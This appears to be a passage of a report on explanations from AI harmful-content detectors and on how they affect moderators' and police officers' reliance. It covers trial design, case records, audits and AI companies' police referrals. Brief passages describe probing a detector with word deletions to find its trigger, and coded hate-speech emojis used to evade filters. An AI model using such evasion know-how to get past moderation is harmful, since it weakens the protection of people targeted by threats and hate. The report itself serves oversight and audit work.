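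Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested bad explanations directly. They took 100 tweets and had GPT-3 argue that each was hateful and also that it wasn't, regardless of the truth. The 2,400 crowdworkers in the study rated hatefulness from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings when GPT-3 gave a direct answer:

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
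|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet isn't hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

A one-sided explanation moved people towards its conclusion in three of the four cases. Arguing that a hateful tweet was hateful made no difference, perhaps because people already thought so. Showing both arguments barely changed the average ratings.

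Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, judged against the majority view of people who had seen no explanation. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, because each version of a tweet had only three raters, different people judged the tweet with and without the explanation, and the original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence that the explanations persuaded people.

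The format that misled people least showed both arguments with GPT-3's reasoning written out in steps. It averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it rated the tweet without scrolling to the end. Moderators who have 18 seconds per post would be even less likely to finish it.

Sekwenz and colleagues found a much larger benefit from showing arguments on both sides. Their 450 lay participants reported illegal posts and chose which German criminal law each post broke. One group saw a single law suggested by an AI assistant, with a short rationale. Another saw the assistant's arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected. A third group had no help. The researchers made the assistant right about one post and wrong about another for each participant who used it.

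| Help from the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 87% | 46% |
| Arguments for and against several laws | 82% | 74% |

By these figures, the single suggestion gives higher average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. When the AI was right, the median decision took 204 seconds with the single suggestion and 236 seconds with the arguments. The benefit may not come from the arguments themselves, because the group that saw them also had no preselected answer to accept. A moderator looking at a flag always knows what the detector recommends, so adding a harmless reading beside the harmful one might help less than the arguments did in this study.

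### From crowdworkers to professionals

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowdworkers, so their results may not apply to professional moderators. Intent tags slowed Carvallo's participants by six seconds per post, whereas Snapchat's moderators became faster with similar tags. The tags differed in detail and so did the posts, but experience probably explains part of the difference in speed, because moderators recognise the part of the rule a tag refers to and crowdworkers have to work out what it means.

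Crowdworkers also have more to learn from an explanation, because they read the rules only a few minutes before they start. An explanation that reminds them what counts as hate speech can raise their accuracy without telling them anything new about the post. Professionals already know the rule, which may be why the rule text didn't help them. A 12-point gain in a crowdworker study is therefore weak evidence that a platform's own staff would improve as much.

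Professionals could be more or less vulnerable to wrong explanations. They have better grounds for disagreeing, and a platform may check their decisions. But they see hundreds of flags a day for months, and after a long run of correct explanations they may stop checking them. Hour-long experiments can't detect this. Even the Snapchat experiment tested moderators on an unfamiliar set of posts, not over months of routine use.

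### Experiments with police officers

The experiments with police officers tested systems that predict where to send patrols, not detectors of harmful text. They are still relevant because they examine how officers treat advice that conflicts with their own judgement. Automation bias could lead officers to accept a computer's advice instead of looking for other evidence, while confirmation bias could lead them to accept it only when it fits what they already believe.

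Selten and colleagues gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. Interviews with other officers had established which place most police would favour. A mock AI tool recommended either that place or the other one, with or without an explanation. For the robbery, one explanation was that robbers often flee by the highway.

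Officers completed 294 scenarios and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 when the recommendation matched police judgement. When it didn't, trust averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Matching police judgement had a statistically significant effect on trust, but explanations did not. Officers were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more. Selten and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias is a greater concern than automation bias in this kind of work.

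The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of explanations on trust. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40), and the interval includes an effect as large as that of matching advice, about 0.38. Officers' trust in the contrary advice was also above the midpoint of the scale, so they didn't reject it outright. Because neither place was the correct answer, the experiment could measure trust and agreement but not accuracy or appropriate reliance.

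If the result applies to text, officers would tend to correct the detector's errors that surprise them and miss those that match their expectations. Suppose a detector scores posts by young men from one neighbourhood too high, and an officer already regards those men as dangerous. The officer's review would do little to correct that error, and an explanation might only give the officer another reason to believe the flag.

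Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, did include wrong advice. They asked 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 lay people to choose areas for police patrols over eight rounds. Participants read investigation notes and made a choice, then saw the AI's choice and could change their own. The AI was wrong in half the rounds. Each group saw a text explanation, a graphical one, both or neither.

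No explanation format improved appropriate trust on any of the researchers' measures, including whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. The officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds and the lay participants in about three. Officers who saw text and graphics together reported more trust than the others (61 compared with 41 on a scale from −100 to 100), but their decisions were no better. The 12 officers were split into four groups, so the higher trust score comes from about three people. Twelve lay participants said they accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

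The task may have made good decisions nearly impossible. Mehrotra and colleagues decided in advance which area was correct, and in one round both the notes and the AI pointed to a wrong one, which participants had no way to discover. Reviewers of text can often spot a mistake more easily because they can compare an explanation with the message.

*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, a 2025 book chapter by Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, treats an explanation as one of several influences on whether an officer relies on AI appropriately. Others include characteristics of the officer, the task and the organisation. The chapter also points to limitations in both general laboratory studies and studies of particular applications. A successful trial in one police unit therefore doesn't show that an explanation will work in another. A unit that must respond within minutes may use the same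 explanation differently from one that has a week.

### How accuracy can rise while reliance gets worse

Most studies of appropriate reliance ask people to decide twice, once before they see the AI's advice and once after. This separates people whom the advice influenced from people who would have agreed with it anyway. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures that use both decisions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

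$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right}}.$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the opposite cases:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong}}.$$

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A reviewer might first take the Marcus message for a joke, then see the flag and change the decision to "threat". That switch raises RAIR if the message was a threat and lowers RSR if it was a joke.

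In an invented example, a platform tests an explanation on 1,000 flags, 800 right and 200 wrong. Before seeing the flags, reviewers judge 500 of the 800 harmful messages and 40 of the 200 harmless ones to be harmful. After seeing them, some reviewers change "harmless" to "harmful", and more do so when the flag comes with an explanation.

| Result | Flag alone | Flag with explanation |
|---|---|---|
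| Right flags accepted, out of 800 | 600 | 720 |
| Wrong flags accepted, out of 200 | 60 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 82% |
| RAIR | 100/300 = 0.33 | 220/300 = 0.73 |
| RSR | 140/160 = 0.88 | 100/160 = 0.63 |

Accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but reviewers also accept 50% of the detector's errors, up from 30%. The explanation makes them more willing to accept any flag, and accuracy improves only because most of the flags in the test are right.

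On the example platform, 90 of the 10,090 daily flags are right and 10,000 are wrong. If reviewers accept the same shares of right and wrong flags as in the test, the explanation increases the number of real threats they catch from about 68 to 81. It also increases the number of false flags they accept from 3,000 to 5,000, so their overall accuracy falls from 70% to 50%.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of flags that are right. An explanation that increases the acceptance of right flags by $\Delta_1$ and of wrong flags by $\Delta_0$ improves accuracy only if

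$$q\,\Delta_1 > (1-q)\,\Delta_0.$$

Here $\Delta_1$ is 0.15 and $\Delta_0$ is 0.20, so the explanation improves accuracy only if more than 57% of the flags are right. In the example platform's highest score band, 56% are right. The same explanation would therefore barely change accuracy in that band and would lower it considerably in the rest of the queue.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. With the explanation, reviewers wrongly accept about 150 more flags for each additional threat they catch. A platform might tolerate that if accepting a flag only sends the message to a second reviewer, but not if it leads to a ban or a police visit.

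Real explanations can have this one-sided effect. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an experiment in which explanations helped people accept correct advice (RAIR) but had no significant effect on their ability to reject incorrect advice (RSR).

But explanations don't always have this effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Explanations from a language model made participants more likely to accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. Participants were right 72.5% of the time when they saw the explanations and 48.5% when they saw only the model's answers. LSAT questions may suit explanations particularly well because readers can check an argument against a short text that contains everything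 they need.

### A trial with seeded errors

A platform or police force can measure appropriate reliance by giving its own reviewers flags whose correctness it already knows. The trial should include wrong explanations as well as wrong flags, because a reviewer may handle one but not the other. The four combinations below use versions of the Marcus message:

| Flag | Explanation | Example | Right response |
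|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | A real threat; the highlight is on "He knows what he did", which raised the score | Accept |
| Right | Wrong | A real threat; the highlight is on "gym", which had no effect | Accept anyway |
| Wrong | Faithful | A joke; the highlight is on "Friday", which raised the score | Reject |
| Wrong | Wrong | A joke; the explanation is "names a target and implies revenge", although "Friday" raised the score | Reject anyway |

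If faithful explanations are useful, reviewers should reject more of the false flags when they see "Friday" highlighted than when they see no explanation. If they accept more of the false flags when given a persuasive but wrong reason, the increase measures the damage such reasons can do. Average accuracy would not show either effect.

The trial could run as follows:

1. Experienced reviewers read each message with its surrounding conversation, without seeing the detector's output, and decide whether it is harmful. The organisers analyse messages on which they disagree separately.
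2. The organisers choose real detector errors from past cases, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. They test each explanation by deleting or replacing words, so that they know which are faithful.
3. Each reviewer works in three settings: the flag alone, the flag with an explanation, and the flag with random words highlighted. The order varies, and different sets of messages rotate through the settings, as at Snapchat.
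4. Some messages that the detector passed are mixed in, so that reviewers can't assume the detector flagged everything they see.
5. Half the reviewers record a decision before they see the detector's output. The other half see everything at once, as they would at work.

The last step is needed because recording a first decision may change the result. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the few methods that improved appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed. A trial in which everyone decides twice could therefore make an explanation look safer than it would be in a normal queue. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated for the half who decide once, but their decisions can show how often reviewers accept right and wrong flags in realistic conditions.

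To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of false flags that reviewers accept, the organisers need about 350 decisions on false flags in each setting. That figure assumes the decisions are independent. Dozens of decisions by the same reviewer aren't, so the trial needs several times as many. If 25 reviewers each judged 60 false flags per setting, they would make 1,500 decisions in each. Adding 60 right flags and 30 passed messages per setting brings the total to 450 messages per reviewer across the three settings. At a minute each, that takes seven and a half hours, which the organisers could spread over several shifts.

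Before the trial starts, evaluators should decide how large an increase in accepted errors they will tolerate. Otherwise, they may be tempted to excuse an increase because speed or average accuracy improved. They should also recalculate the results for the mix of true and false flags that reviewers see in practice. This gives only an estimate, because reviewers may behave differently when half of flags are false than when 99% are. A platform can check the estimate by hiding a few cases with known answers in the ordinary queue for several months, which would also show whether reviewers gradually stop reading the explanations.

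In a police trial, investigators should be able to ask for more evidence as well as accept or reject a flag, because that may be the right response to an ambiguous message like the one about Marcus. The organisers should ask officers in advance which kinds of sender and message they expect to be dangerous. Some of the seeded errors should then match those expectations and others contradict them. If officers catch only the errors that contradict their expectations, the explanations aren't protecting the people whom both the detector and the officers wrongly suspect.

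## Putting the explanation into the case file and checking it in use

Reviewers who reject false flags in a trial may accept them a year later, after the vendor has updated the detector and the reviewers have got used to its explanations. To notice the change, a platform or police force has to record what the detector returned and what the reviewer's screen showed at the time of each flag, because nobody can reconstruct these once the detector has been replaced.

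### The record for one flag

The table shows a completed record for the Marcus message. Everything in it is invented, and in this version the chat also contains a message about a knife.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | "Tell Marcus I'll be outside the gym on Friday. He knows what he did." Sent 3 November 2026, 20:14, in a private chat of nine people |
| Context the reviewer read | 46 messages since 1 November, including "Marcus put my brother in hospital" and, at 20:16, "Got the knife off my uncle" |
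| Detector and its input | Threat encoder, version 3.2; it read each message separately and no account history |
| Score and threshold | 0.91, threshold 0.80; in this score band, 1.5% of flags are right. The knife message scored 0.35 |
| Policy clause | Rule 4.2, threats of violence, in the wording of 1 October 2026; software attached it to the label "violent threat" |
| Explanation and method | "Friday" highlighted; Partition SHAP with masked words |
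| Test results | 0.20 without "Friday"; 0.24 with "Thursday" in its place; 0.90 without the second sentence |
| Reviewer's own reasons | "Names Marcus, a place and a day. Has a motive and a knife. A friend begs him to stop and he doesn't claim to be joking." Saved at 20:38, before the highlight appeared |
| Decision | Shift lead approved at 20:44; reviewer suspended the account and called the police at 20:47 |
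| Outcome | Added 12 November: police found the knife and spoke to both families. Flag right, cue poor |

The detector flagged the chat because of the word "Friday" and missed the message about the knife, so it was only by luck that a person found a real threat. If the platform recorded only "threat, confirmed", it would count the flag as a success and leave the fault unfixed.

The encoder never received the text of rule 4.2, so the record shows how the clause was added. For a reasoning guard, the platform should also keep the policy text from the prompt and the guard's full written reason.

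The outcome is probably the hardest entry to fill in, because it depends on the police reporting back. Without the outcome, a platform can only compare its referrals with its own reviewers' opinions.

Jung (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a lawyer's column for the Korean news site iNews24, argues that a company should keep the grounds for each decision and the chain of approval in a form that nobody can change afterwards. One way to do this is to give each record a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

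$$h_n = H(r_n \,\Vert\, h_{n-1}),$$

where $r_n$ is the new record, $\Vert$ joins two texts, and $H$ turns any text into a short string that changes if the text does. Altering an old record then changes every later fingerprint. The company also has to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider regularly, or it could simply recalculate them all. Later entries, such as the outcome, become new records that refer to the old one.

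The example platform would create about 10,000 records a day about people whose messages were harmless. It should delete the text of dismissed flags once the time for complaints and audits has passed, and keep only the scores, dates and decisions. If $r_n$ contains a fingerprint of the message instead of the message, deleting the text doesn't break the chain.

### Four versions of the record

| Reader | Version |
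|---|---|
| Reviewer | At first, the message, the nearest messages and "Possible threat, rule 4.2. Of flags like this, 1 or 2 in 100 are right." After a first judgement: "The score falls from 0.91 to 0.20 without 'Friday'. The detector read only this message." |
| Investigator | The 46 messages with senders and times, the reviewer's reasons, and "Software brought this chat to our attention. A reviewer then read the messages listed here, and this report rests on them." |
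| User | "We suspended your account because your messages of 3 November about Marcus and a knife threaten violence, which rule 4.2 forbids. Software found the chat and a person made the decision. You can appeal until 3 May 2027." |
| Defence | The whole record, with private details of other people removed, and a way to rerun version 3.2 |

The reviewer never sees the raw score of 0.91, which is easy to mistake for a probability. The investigator receives no score. The list of messages matters because American courts ask which ones someone at the company had already read. The user's version leaves out "Friday" but is still honest, because the reviewer suspended the account for the threat.

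The defence needs the parts of the explanation that the others don't. A lawyer could use the "Friday" result to argue that the detector flags people on arbitrary grounds, or use the knife message's low score to question a claim that the system is reliable. Neither argument removes the knife message from the evidence, but the defence can't make either one if the platform has kept only a summary.

### The reviewer's own reasons

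If a platform saved time by copying the detector's explanation into the reviewer's reason box and asking the reviewer to approve it, the record would contain the same opinion twice, and a complaint handler couldn't tell whether anyone had read the message. In the Marcus record, the detector's explanation and the reviewer's reasons differ, so the engineers can see that the detector was right for a bad reason.

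Copied text can also change the decision. When Wang, Hee and colleagues tested GPT-3 arguments, people's ratings moved towards whichever side the arguments supported. The reason box should therefore start empty, and the explanation should appear only after the reviewer has saved a first judgement. A reviewer who then changes their mind can add a second entry without overwriting the first. These pairs of entries also provide the data for calculating RAIR and RSR in everyday use.

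Writing a reason for each of the 10,090 daily flags would take reviewers 126 hours, at 45 seconds per flag. They could instead dismiss flags by picking a reason from a list and write a sentence or two only when they act. If they act on 200 flags a day, the writing would take two and a half hours.

### Why a police referral should rest on the text

Before sending a report to the police, the reviewer can delete the score from the draft and ask whether the rest still justifies sending it. The Marcus referral passes this test because it contains a named target, a place, a day, a motive and a weapon. The police can look for the knife and ask whether Marcus injured the brother, but they can't check the score of 0.91.

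Police who receive many tips may need some way to rank them. A planned date two or three days away shows the urgency of a particular flag more clearly than a score does, because even a calibrated score only describes a group of flags.

The text also has to include enough of the conversation. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026), a BBC News Brasil report, describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whose messages to ChatGPT, according to police, indicated a plan to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI's safety system raised an alert, and the company informed the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. State police received the case on 16 June 2026 and arrested him three days later, a day before they believed he would act. In one message he claimed to have offered someone money to kill him and the boy, a claim police can investigate without knowing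 anything about the detector.

A court released him after 54 days because the police hadn't finished their investigation and prosecutors hadn't charged him. The court did not rule that the messages were harmless, and it banned him from contacting his son. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that his lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't see what he was answering. The replies might show that the exchange was a role-play, or that he kept returning to the plan after the chatbot had tried to discourage him.

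### What AI companies disclose about their referrals

In September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she was going to shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night that she had got a new gun. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, a Gizmodo article based on local coverage of the arrest report, writes that Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages and human reviewers decided to alert the police. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that deputies arrested her at home after Anthropic's referral. She faces a charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude like a diary.

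*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) relays the other known case from a police report obtained by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. On a Friday in August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told the Standard that he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September. There may be more cases, since Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article whose headline gives a count of at least three since August.

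The San Francisco case shows why the record needs the times when a message was flagged, read and decided on. The public dates fit two explanations. The message may have sat unread all weekend after the detector flagged it on Friday, or a reviewer may have read it at once and spent three days deciding. The first delay would call for more weekend staff, and the second for a clearer threshold.

Companies publish some of the rules and few of the results:

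| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person read the flag first? | Yes in the Florida case, according to the arrest report | Yes, according to its published procedure |
| What is the threshold? | A good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Who decides? | Not public, according to Brinsa | Trained staff investigate, with experts helping on hard cases; the procedure doesn't name who makes the final decision |
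| How many referrals? | At least two known from the press | Over 200 from July to September 2026 |
| How many proved justified? | Not public | Not in the October figures |

The chatbots can't fill these gaps. Brinsa describes a study, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, in which Aaronson and Moreno asked several chatbots who sends a conversation to human review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that it didn't know Anthropic's thresholds. ERNIE 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered that threats of violence go automatically to human moderators in real time. But the English terms for a preview of the service allow the operator to review conversations without requiring it to. A chatbot's description of its own oversight is another plausible explanation that may be unfaithful.

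OpenAI's total of over 200 referrals is hard to interpret because, as Rijo points out, the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the announcement left out the number of banned accounts. OpenAI is more precise in other areas. For example, its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation for the first half of 2026.

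The announcement linked to two news reports, one on the Brazilian case, to support the claim that referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Two chosen examples can't show how often referrals are right. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many flags its staff read, how many they referred, and what the police found in each case. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing any of these figures.

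Two hundred referrals a quarter is only two or three a day, so a company could easily have a second person check each one before it goes out, and ask the police later what they found.

The Tumbler Ridge case, in which OpenAI banned an account without telling the police, shows that decisions not to refer need the same record. Jung reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April 2026. British Columbia sued the company in California in September, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) also reports. The province wants compensation for public costs and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that suggest violence.

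Plaintiffs in the lawsuits over the shooting are demanding the chat logs and internal documents. A record of the threshold in force, the messages that were read, the reasons for and against the decision, and the name of the person who signed it would supply much of this, but it wouldn't show whether the threshold was right. Jung points out that a case falling below a company's own threshold doesn't prove that the company met its legal duty of care.

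Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. Jung notes that under Korean law, a company that volunteers a user's conversations to the police may face a dispute over whether the danger was urgent enough to justify the disclosure. A company that looks for threats may also carry more responsibility than one that never looks, which could discourage companies from looking.

### How much to tell the user

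Users who are told only "your post broke our rules" can't contest the decision or avoid repeating the mistake. *The need for greater transparency* (Rogers, 2025) reviews research on how platforms moderate posts that come close to extremism. In the surveys it cites, users were confused about which content had triggered a penalty, and only half were confident they understood the platform's action. Platforms often name a broad policy, such as hate speech, but not the part of it that the post broke. One user was told they had seven days to appeal but not how.

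Rogers also accepts that too much detail would help people post harmful material in ways that avoid detection. Some extremists already write in code to do this. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, an October 2026 comment to Meta's Oversight Board by CyberWell, a nonprofit that tracks online antisemitism, reports that some users write a juice-box emoji for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A notice that quoted the emoji and explained its hidden meaning would help someone who had posted about a packed lunch, but it would also alert an antisemitic group that it needed a new code.

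CyberWell expects language models to improve the explanations that users receive, but considers coded language, humour and disclaimers still difficult for them. A model can't explain coded language it fails to detect, and if it detects it where there is none, it will write convincing reasons for flagging harmless posts.

A platform can avoid much of the conflict by separating the grounds for its decision from what triggered the detector. Telling the sender of the Marcus message that it broke rule 4.2 gives him little help in evading the detector, because he already knows what he wrote and the rule is public. Learning that the score falls to 0.20 without "Friday" would help him a great deal.

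However, keeping the trigger secret gives limited protection. There are only 14 ways to delete one word from the message, so anyone could find "Friday" by sending at most 14 versions. If the platform suspended the account after each flagged attempt, the sender could lose 13 accounts, which would deter a casual user but perhaps not an organised group.

A platform has several options between a bare notice and full disclosure:

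- It can give every user the passage and the specific part of the rule, and keep the word scores back.
- It can give more detail for insults and hate speech, where people often misunderstand the rule, than for grooming, where an offender could use the detail to reach another child.
- It can show the full record, in confidence, to an independent appeal body or auditor.
- It can release the trigger after replacing the detector that relied on it.

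The platform should give the user at least the passage and the specific rule, since the user can't appeal sensibly without them. Withholding the trigger is easiest to defend when a person made the decision based on the text. If software alone removed the message, the trigger was the actual reason, and EU law probably requires the platform to disclose something about it. A platform that wants to protect its triggers therefore has a good reason to have a person make the decision.

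A platform could measure how much evasion detailed notices cause. For less dangerous violations, it could give randomly chosen users a more detailed notice, then compare how often users in each group win appeals and break the same rule again. It would also have to check for rewritten posts that the detector misses, because flags could fall if users were evading detection rather than following the rules.

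### Auditing a random sample

An explanation method that passed its tests before purchase can fail later, when users adopt new slang or the vendor changes the model. To check for this, the platform can audit a random sample of explanations, running the deletion tests on highlights and checking written reasons for contradictions and invented facts. It should decide what counts as a failure before the audit starts.

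Suppose 300 explanations all pass. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is about 1% for $n = 300$. On the example platform, that could still mean about 100 bad explanations a day. Finding a few failures raises the limit:

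| Failures among 300 | The true rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

These limits assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, a 1% limit has to be divided by 0.8, so an audit that finds no failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.25%.

These limits on the failure rate also apply only to the whole queue. If 4% of flags are in Turkish, a sample of 300 contains about 12 Turkish ones, and even if all 12 pass, the failure rate for Turkish could still be as high as 22%. The auditor needs a separate sample for each language that matters, and 60 passes with no failures would lower the limit to about 5%. Bans and police referrals are rarer and more serious than other decisions, so a platform should audit a larger share of them, or all.

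Ten audits a day make 300 in a month and can catch a sudden fault sooner. If an update breaks 5% of explanations, the chance of finding none of them in 60 audits is under 5%, so the platform would probably discover the fault within six days. The count has to start again after each update.

### Warning signs

Everyday data can show signs of a problem before the audit does. Most of these signs also have an innocent explanation, so they are a reason to look at cases rather than proof of a fault.

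| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer almost never overrules the detector | Hide known false flags in the reviewer's queue | The queue holds only flags that are nearly always right |
| Decisions take less time than reading the text would | Compare the times with the length of the messages | Many users have posted copies of one text |
| The same reason appears on unlike cases | Give people a message with four reasons, one of them its own; random guessing is right a quarter of the time | Many posts broke the rule in the same way |
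| Reviewers' reasons repeat the machine's wording | Compare the two texts in the record | Both quote the rule |
| Successful appeals cluster in one language or group | Compare reversal rates, then read the cases | That group appeals only the clearest mistakes |
| A group with many removals rarely appeals | Check whether the notice and appeal form exist in its language | The removals were correct |

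How often a reviewer should overrule the detector depends on how many of the queue's flags are wrong. In the band that contains the Marcus message, a careful reviewer would overrule about 98 flags in 100, so a reviewer who overrules only 5 is accepting nearly everything. In a queue where 95% of flags are right, overruling about 5 in 100 would be normal.

Clusters of appeals need a similar comparison. Suppose a platform reverses 30% of the decisions that users appeal, but 25 of the 50 appealed decisions on Arabic text. At the overall rate, it would expect to reverse 15, with a standard error of about 3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The example is realistic because Rogers cites incidents in which platforms removed too much harmless Arabic material while looking for extremism. But an auditor who compares 40 languages at the usual 5% level can expect about two to stand out by chance,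 and should check any that stand out again with the next month's appeals.

A lack of appeals isn't reassuring either. Rogers describes how people who expect unfair moderation may stop posting, and they may well stop appealing too.

### Meta's moderation in 2026

Several of these signs appear in reports about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 the company announced that it would use AI more to judge accounts and handle appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation into what followed. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, learned that Meta had flagged her accounts for fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused the appeal and ruled out further review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans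 and let a person review appeals.

Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. A record of the offending posts and the logins behind them might have revealed the hack quickly, but she made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts that the *Times* raised. If so, the cases provide little evidence about the new AI's accuracy but more about appeals, because a wrongly banned user needs a working appeal whichever tool issued the ban.

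*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the new approach was a mess. They described teams with half or two-thirds of their former staff and AI systems that struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. They said wrongful removals had become harder to fix, even for users who know someone at the company.

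Meta answered that in its latest tests, its more advanced systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more actual violations. Without the error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the systems were wrong 1.74% of the time compared with 2% for humans, or 17.4% compared with 20%. If the 13% refers to the rate of mistakes, a system that made 15% more decisions than humans would affect about as many people with its mistakes. It also matters who decided what counted as a mistake, and whether they had seen the system's decision first.

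Meta's average and the employees' complaints can both be true. Suppose human moderators are wrong in 10% of decisions in every language. The AI is wrong in 8% of English decisions, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and in 15% of the rest. Its overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 8\% + 0.1 \times 15\% = 8.7\%,$$

which is exactly 13% lower than the human rate. Yet users of the other languages suffer half as many mistakes again as before. These percentages are invented, but Meta could test the possibility by publishing its error rates for each language, along with the share of appeals that a person decided.
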